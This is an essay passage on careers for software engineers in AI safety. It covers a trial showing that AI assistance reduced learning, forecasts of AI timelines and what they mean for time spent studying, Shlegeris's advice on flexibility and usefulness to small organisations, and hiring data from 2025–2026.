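Engineers can now ask an AI to write the compiler, and many will be tempted to, even when they are writing it for practice. A randomised trial suggests that they would learn less if they did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Half the participants could use an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

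The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, a difference of about two grade points, and was not significantly faster. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Those who had the assistant do all the work saved some time but learned little about the library.

Shen and Tamkin attributed the higher scores of the group without help to encountering errors and resolving them alone. This is close to Shlegeris's explanation of why their unsupervised projects had taught them so much, and the study is better evidence than the project list because it assigned help at random. But participants spent only about half an hour learning one library and took the quiz immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted for months, or whether it would be larger for someone who spent weeks on a compiler.

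The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns. In three, people asked for explanations, asked only conceptual questions, or checked that they understood the code the assistant had written, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or repair the code and scored between 24% and 39%. Each pattern involved only a few participants, and because they chose how to use the assistant, the curious ones might have done better anyway.

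The assistant in the trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current agents would finish the tasks much faster and would probably leave even fewer errors for a learner to learn from. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues that people will still need enough skill to catch errors and guide the output when the stakes are high. An engineer following Strategy 1 today could reasonably write the practice project by hand, ask an AI to explain what they don't understand, and let agents write code that only needs to get a job done.

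### How many years are left

Becoming an exceptional engineer takes years, and in 2019 Shlegeris expected to have that time. A questioner was surprised by Shlegeris's 50-year threshold for working on AI safety. Shlegeris replied that they expected the world to change radically over the next 100 years, perhaps through some other technology, and wanted to work on whichever change would matter first. They also said that safety work would lose much of its value if people no longer had an advantage over AI at doing it, and thought this "would be pretty obvious if it happened". It may be less obvious than they expected, because AI agents are taking over some tasks long before others.

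Forecast timelines are now much shorter. In November 2026, all the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

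The AI Futures Project's own forecasting model had recently produced a more cautious estimate. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that its median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. When they added the trend from their experiments, the date moved to late 2028, though they called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Superintelligence is a different milestone from replacing the best researchers, which AI could do some time earlier.

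How much study is worthwhile depends on how long engineers can still do useful work. If full-time study would double what an engineer can achieve, but they would achieve nothing while studying, they must then work for at least as long as they studied to make up the lost time. Three years of study therefore pays off only if at least six years remain, a condition easily met on the timescale Shlegeris had in mind. If useful human work ends in mid-2030, about three and a half years from now, the limit is about 21 months of study. If it ends in a year, the limit is six months. If study makes the engineer only 25% more productive, these limits fall to about eight months and ten weeks, respectively.

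The shorter forecasts are a stronger argument against taking years off than against choosing work that teaches a lot, because engineers who learn on the job lose much less time. Someone who believes the 2027 forecast should probably apply now and concentrate on skills that help within months, such as checking agents' code and testing whether a result is real. The 2030 forecast leaves time for a year of varied projects. The hardest case is the undergraduate whom Shlegeris advised to follow their interests, because a four-year degree begun this autumn would end in 2030. Such a student might do better to start contributing to safety research while still at university and leave projects like the compiler for the holidays.

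## Staying available and useful to small organisations

A small organisation gains nothing from an exceptional engineer who can't leave their current job or doesn't want the work on offer. Shlegeris dealt with this problem in Strategy 2, "becoming really useful". He started by asking why EA organisations can't just hire software engineers from outside the movement. Where they can, an engineer who shares the organisation's aims adds little by taking the job, and does more good by offering something the organisation can't easily hire for.

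### What outsiders were less willing to do

Shlegeris offered five sample answers, each leading to a habit that engineers could develop, and ranked the habits roughly by importance, with flexibility first. Shlegeris thought outsiders were often too risk-averse to join a strange little organisation that might fold after four months. To help engineers take that risk, Shlegeris advised keeping some runway (the months a person can live on savings without pay) and some freedom in the rest of their lives.

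Outsiders were also less keen on odd jobs, such as building the 80,000 Hours career quiz or small web apps to speed up office work. Shlegeris wanted engineers to accept jobs that were only partly engineering. They could learn this kind of work outside the movement first, as Shlegeris had at Triplebyte.

Trust mattered too, because small organisations often can't supervise an engineer closely. Shlegeris thought it was easier to trust someone who cared about the task and understood the organisation's goals. An engineer could practise working this way at a start-up that let them choose their own projects in an unfamiliar industry (Shlegeris's example was spoon manufacturing). Someone who finds and fixes what slows a spoon factory down, without being told to, can later do the same for a research team.

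Shlegeris advised engineers to be willing to take time off to learn, especially if an EA organisation would pay for it, because few outsiders would spend months studying a subject that might never lead to a job. He also advised them to lean towards jobs that taught more varied things, even if those jobs were worse in other ways.

The last piece of advice was about candour. Staff at EA organisations often told their managers about weaknesses in their own work, and Shlegeris feared that hiring less open people could damage the whole culture. Shlegeris suggested that engineers be wary of companies with a lot of office politics, which might teach bad habits of thought, but was "very unconfident" about this.

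Many engineers outside EA join start-ups that may fold, but they often get shares in return. A charity can't offer shares, so it may need people with another motive. The argument about candour is weaker, since many engineers outside EA admit their mistakes. An organisation that hires only people who share its habits is also less likely to hear that some of those habits are bad.

### Leaving within two months

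Shlegeris thought flexibility was extremely important, and believed that engineers who could usually leave their job and start at an EA organisation within two months were much more likely to get jobs where they could do a lot of good.

Shlegeris also cared about how people thought about their careers. Some had concrete plans and could discuss the advantages of each path, including what would persuade them to leave a PhD. Others seemed to consider direct work (a job on the problem itself) only because they felt they were supposed to, and gave up at the first obstacle. Finding that someone was flexible in both ways roughly doubled Shlegeris's forecast of that person's impact.

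That figure is a recruiter's estimate, and Shlegeris did not mention comparing earlier forecasts with what people went on to achieve. Flexible people may also be younger, richer or more committed, and might have done more good anyway. A recruiter with vacancies to fill also naturally values people who can start soon.

The cost of flexibility depends mainly on whether an engineer resigns before or after getting an offer. The budget below is an illustration for an engineer who spends $3,500 a month and whose old employer pays them during one month's notice.

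| | Offer in hand | Study, then search | A full year without pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notice period (paid) | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Study | none | 3 months | 6 months |
| Search, or gap before starting | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
| Monthly spending | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Savings needed | $3,500 | $24,500 | $42,000 |

An engineer who studies and applies while still employed can meet the two-month rule with one month's savings. Only people who resign first need the larger sums. A stipend that covered living costs during the three months of study would reduce the middle figure to $14,000. If the new employer shut down after four months, another four-month search would cost $14,000 more. An engineer who must give three months' notice can't meet the rule, however much they have saved, unless their employer lets them go early.

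### Four people who said no

A questioner asked why good people who came close to alignment research decided against it. Shlegeris said the most common reason was that they chose another important problem, but also described four talented people who had recently turned down important technical work on risks to humanity's survival and taken or kept jobs outside EA. Shlegeris felt less technically competent than any of the four.

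One person had a comfortable, highly paid job and found moving too inconvenient, even though the EA job would also have paid well. Another thought artificial general intelligence was unlikely within 30 years, so safety work did not seem urgent. They chose a job that sounded fun and made better use of skills they had spent years developing, and thought they might come back later. A third was in the middle of a PhD and didn't want to leave. The last was unsure whether it was reasonable to hold all of EA's unusual beliefs, and did not feel morally compelled to give up a lucrative job.

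Shlegeris sympathised with everyone except the person in the comfortable job, and evidently respected people who had thought about the question and disagreed, or who had already committed to something else.

Shlegeris did not mention a lack of savings in any of the four stories. More savings would probably not have changed these decisions, which suggests that willingness to move was scarcer than savings, at least among the people Shlegeris most wanted to recruit. Four cases chosen by a recruiter can't show how common each reason was, and they leave out people who would have accepted such a job but never got an offer.

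### Readers whom the advice left out

One questioner in the thread felt "a bit sad and left out" at probably not being one of the smart people Shlegeris seemed to want, and asked about the anxiety over jobs and status in EA. Shlegeris replied that they felt really sad about it. Shlegeris thought the movement should probably keep giving simple messages about what talented graduates should do, but recognised that this hurt people who tried and failed. "I don't know what to do about this," they wrote, except to say how much they respected people who were trying their best.

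Earlier in 2019, before the AMA, Richard Ngo argued in *The career and the community* that people in EA had misled others by calling direct work "talent-constrained". Talented people, particularly recent graduates with little experience, had failed to find EA jobs and become disillusioned.

Aidan O'Gara gave a fuller answer than Shlegeris. O'Gara had once expected 80,000 Hours to tell them how to have a useful career, but its nine priority paths were among the most competitive in the world. O'Gara guessed that 99% of people had little chance in any of them. O'Gara became happier after deciding that finding useful work was their own responsibility.

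O'Gara suggested asking which useful careers one could plausibly enter, and then which of those would do the most good. Someone who can't get a job at a leading EA grant-maker might persuade an ordinary foundation to fund more effective causes. Working at the world's 500th most effective charity would still be worthwhile, and so would giving away a reasonable share of a normal salary. The comment won one of the $50 prizes that Gertler (2020) announced in *EA Forum Prize*.

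Brenton, who worked at 80,000 Hours, agreed that people had to think for themselves but said the priority paths were broader than O'Gara thought. The AI policy path, for example, included graduate school and 161 jobs then on the organisation's job board. Much of 80,000 Hours' advice was also about how to plan any career. Brenton admitted that readers were drawn to a concrete list of top options and 80,000 Hours did not have a great answer to this.

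About 18 months later O'Gara reposted the comment as *Plan Your Career on Paper*. They saw much less frustration on the forum by then and credited 80,000 Hours and others with advising a wider audience. They also urged people to write their plans down, which had made their own career less stressful.

O'Gara's advice is more useful to most people than Strategy 2, but it mainly helps them find good work elsewhere. An engineer who is set on AI safety and keeps getting rejected learns from it that other work is worthwhile, but learns very little about how to get hired.

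### Doing something unusual in an ordinary career

Shlegeris returned to the subject on 30 December in *Thoughts on doing good through non-standard EA career pathways* (2019), crediting friends with most of the good ideas. Shlegeris argued that people who want to do an unusual amount of good probably have to do something unusual. Taking a job that 80,000 Hours recommends, or giving to an exceptionally effective charity, may be unusual enough. People who choose another career have to do something unusual within it.

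Anthropology was the main example, because 80,000 Hours had pointed out that anthropologists helped during an Ebola epidemic. Shlegeris suspected that someone would probably have to do more good than 99% of anthropologists to match the median operations worker at an EA organisation. Shlegeris had little evidence for this. They looked at careers pages and a survey, but also found a paper describing an impressive number of local anthropologists working on malaria control.

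Some of these careers demand very good judgement. A historian who wants to help EA, for example, must work out which questions matter and which methods to use, with few people to ask. Shlegeris doubted their own judgement was good enough for such a career. Web developers have an easier task, since an organisation can tell them what it needs. Even so, Ought still had no engineering lead, and a shortage of web developers had held up projects at LessWrong and OpenAI.

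Shlegeris told web developers to become excellent and make themselves easy to hire. He thought learning to build web apps quickly would help them more than mastering tools that only Google uses. If an organisation offered them a job they didn't want, he advised them to explain why and ask whether they were missing something, because they might find a version of the job that suited both sides. He guessed that people who wouldn't join speculative or early-stage projects were missing about 75% of the good they could expect to do.

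The post also warns people who want to stay where they are against reasoning that, because some unusual careers do a lot of good, the job they already want must be one of them. Stefan Schubert added in the comments that people were often reluctant to challenge such reasoning because doing so might seem insensitive. Another commenter, Siebe Rozendal, asked for more patience, saying that it might take 10 or 20 years to reach a useful position but many people drifted away from EA after two or three.

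The post won the $750 first prize in the Centre for Effective Altruism's monthly *EA Forum Prize*. In the announcement, Gertler, one of the judges, praised its concrete advice but wished for more real examples of people who had done a lot of good in unusual careers. Without them, readers can't tell how often the plan works. Shlegeris chose to say little about people who couldn't get one of the recommended jobs, so the post did little for readers who had felt left out of the AMA.

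### Applying in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now have more vacancies to choose from. The 80,000 Hours job board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023, 105 a month in 2024, and a record number in January 2025, according to the organisation's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well.

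The number of applicants has grown too. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year, nearly as many as Erwan's estimate for the whole field. Many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One organisation recently received 670 applications for a special-projects job.

Experienced engineers are in a better position than graduates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of the jobs advertised at eight AI safety organisations had explicitly senior titles and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations were extremely selective because they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners.

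Employers still want people they can trust to work alone. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They also wanted new staff to "hit the ground running", which puts people who hope to learn on the job at a disadvantage.

The advice about odd jobs also has some support. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for an event in May 2026, said that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted only a few. However, Zurek had heard that hundreds of people applied for many generalist jobs and that almost none met the employer's expectations, which suggests that willingness is not enough.

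Strategy 2 is less relevant to larger employers. Zurek noted that bigger organisations could fill some roles, such as those in finance, with people who knew little about AI safety. Nearly half of the AI company jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. A security engineer can apply for those jobs based on their specialism, and a large company is unlikely to close within four months.

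BlueDot Impact now tells experienced programmers to start applying straight away and not to spend hundreds of hours on machine learning unless they want to design the research themselves. Programmers can scale experiments from a thousand examples to millions, or build better tools for researchers. BlueDot recommends treating the researchers as customers by watching how they work and asking what slows them down. Shlegeris hoped an engineer would learn something similar from the spoon company. BlueDot's writer consulted engineers and safety researchers but was neither.

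Programmers can also test their interest before they resign. BlueDot Impact offers experienced engineers a guide to a first project that takes less than a week, so they can find out which kind of work suits them.

Getting hired takes much longer than two months. One research engineer tells newcomers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. An experienced applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. When employers move this slowly, being able to leave a job within two months is less of an advantage. Applicants can usually stay in their current job, and keep their salary, until they have an offer, and then give notice.

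### Who can afford to be flexible

Some people will still need to stop work to study or search full time, and saving a year's expenses is far easier for some than for others. Suppose two engineers each take home $7,000 a month. One spends $3,500 a month, so it would take 12 months to save the $42,000 needed for a year without pay. The other has children and spends $6,000 a month, so saving the $72,000 needed would take six years.

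The second engineer might do the job just as well as the first. If recruiters treat flexibility as a sign of commitment, they will underrate people with families, debts or relatives to support. Several experienced professionals who recently tried to enter the field said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't. Grants for career changes exist, but one person who made the move found them hard to understand from the outside.

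An engineer in that position would be sensible to keep the job, try a short project in the evenings and resign only after accepting an offer. This can still be difficult, because some employers ask candidates to do an in-person trial lasting several days, which can mean using up holiday, paying for childcare and, for people abroad, getting a visa.
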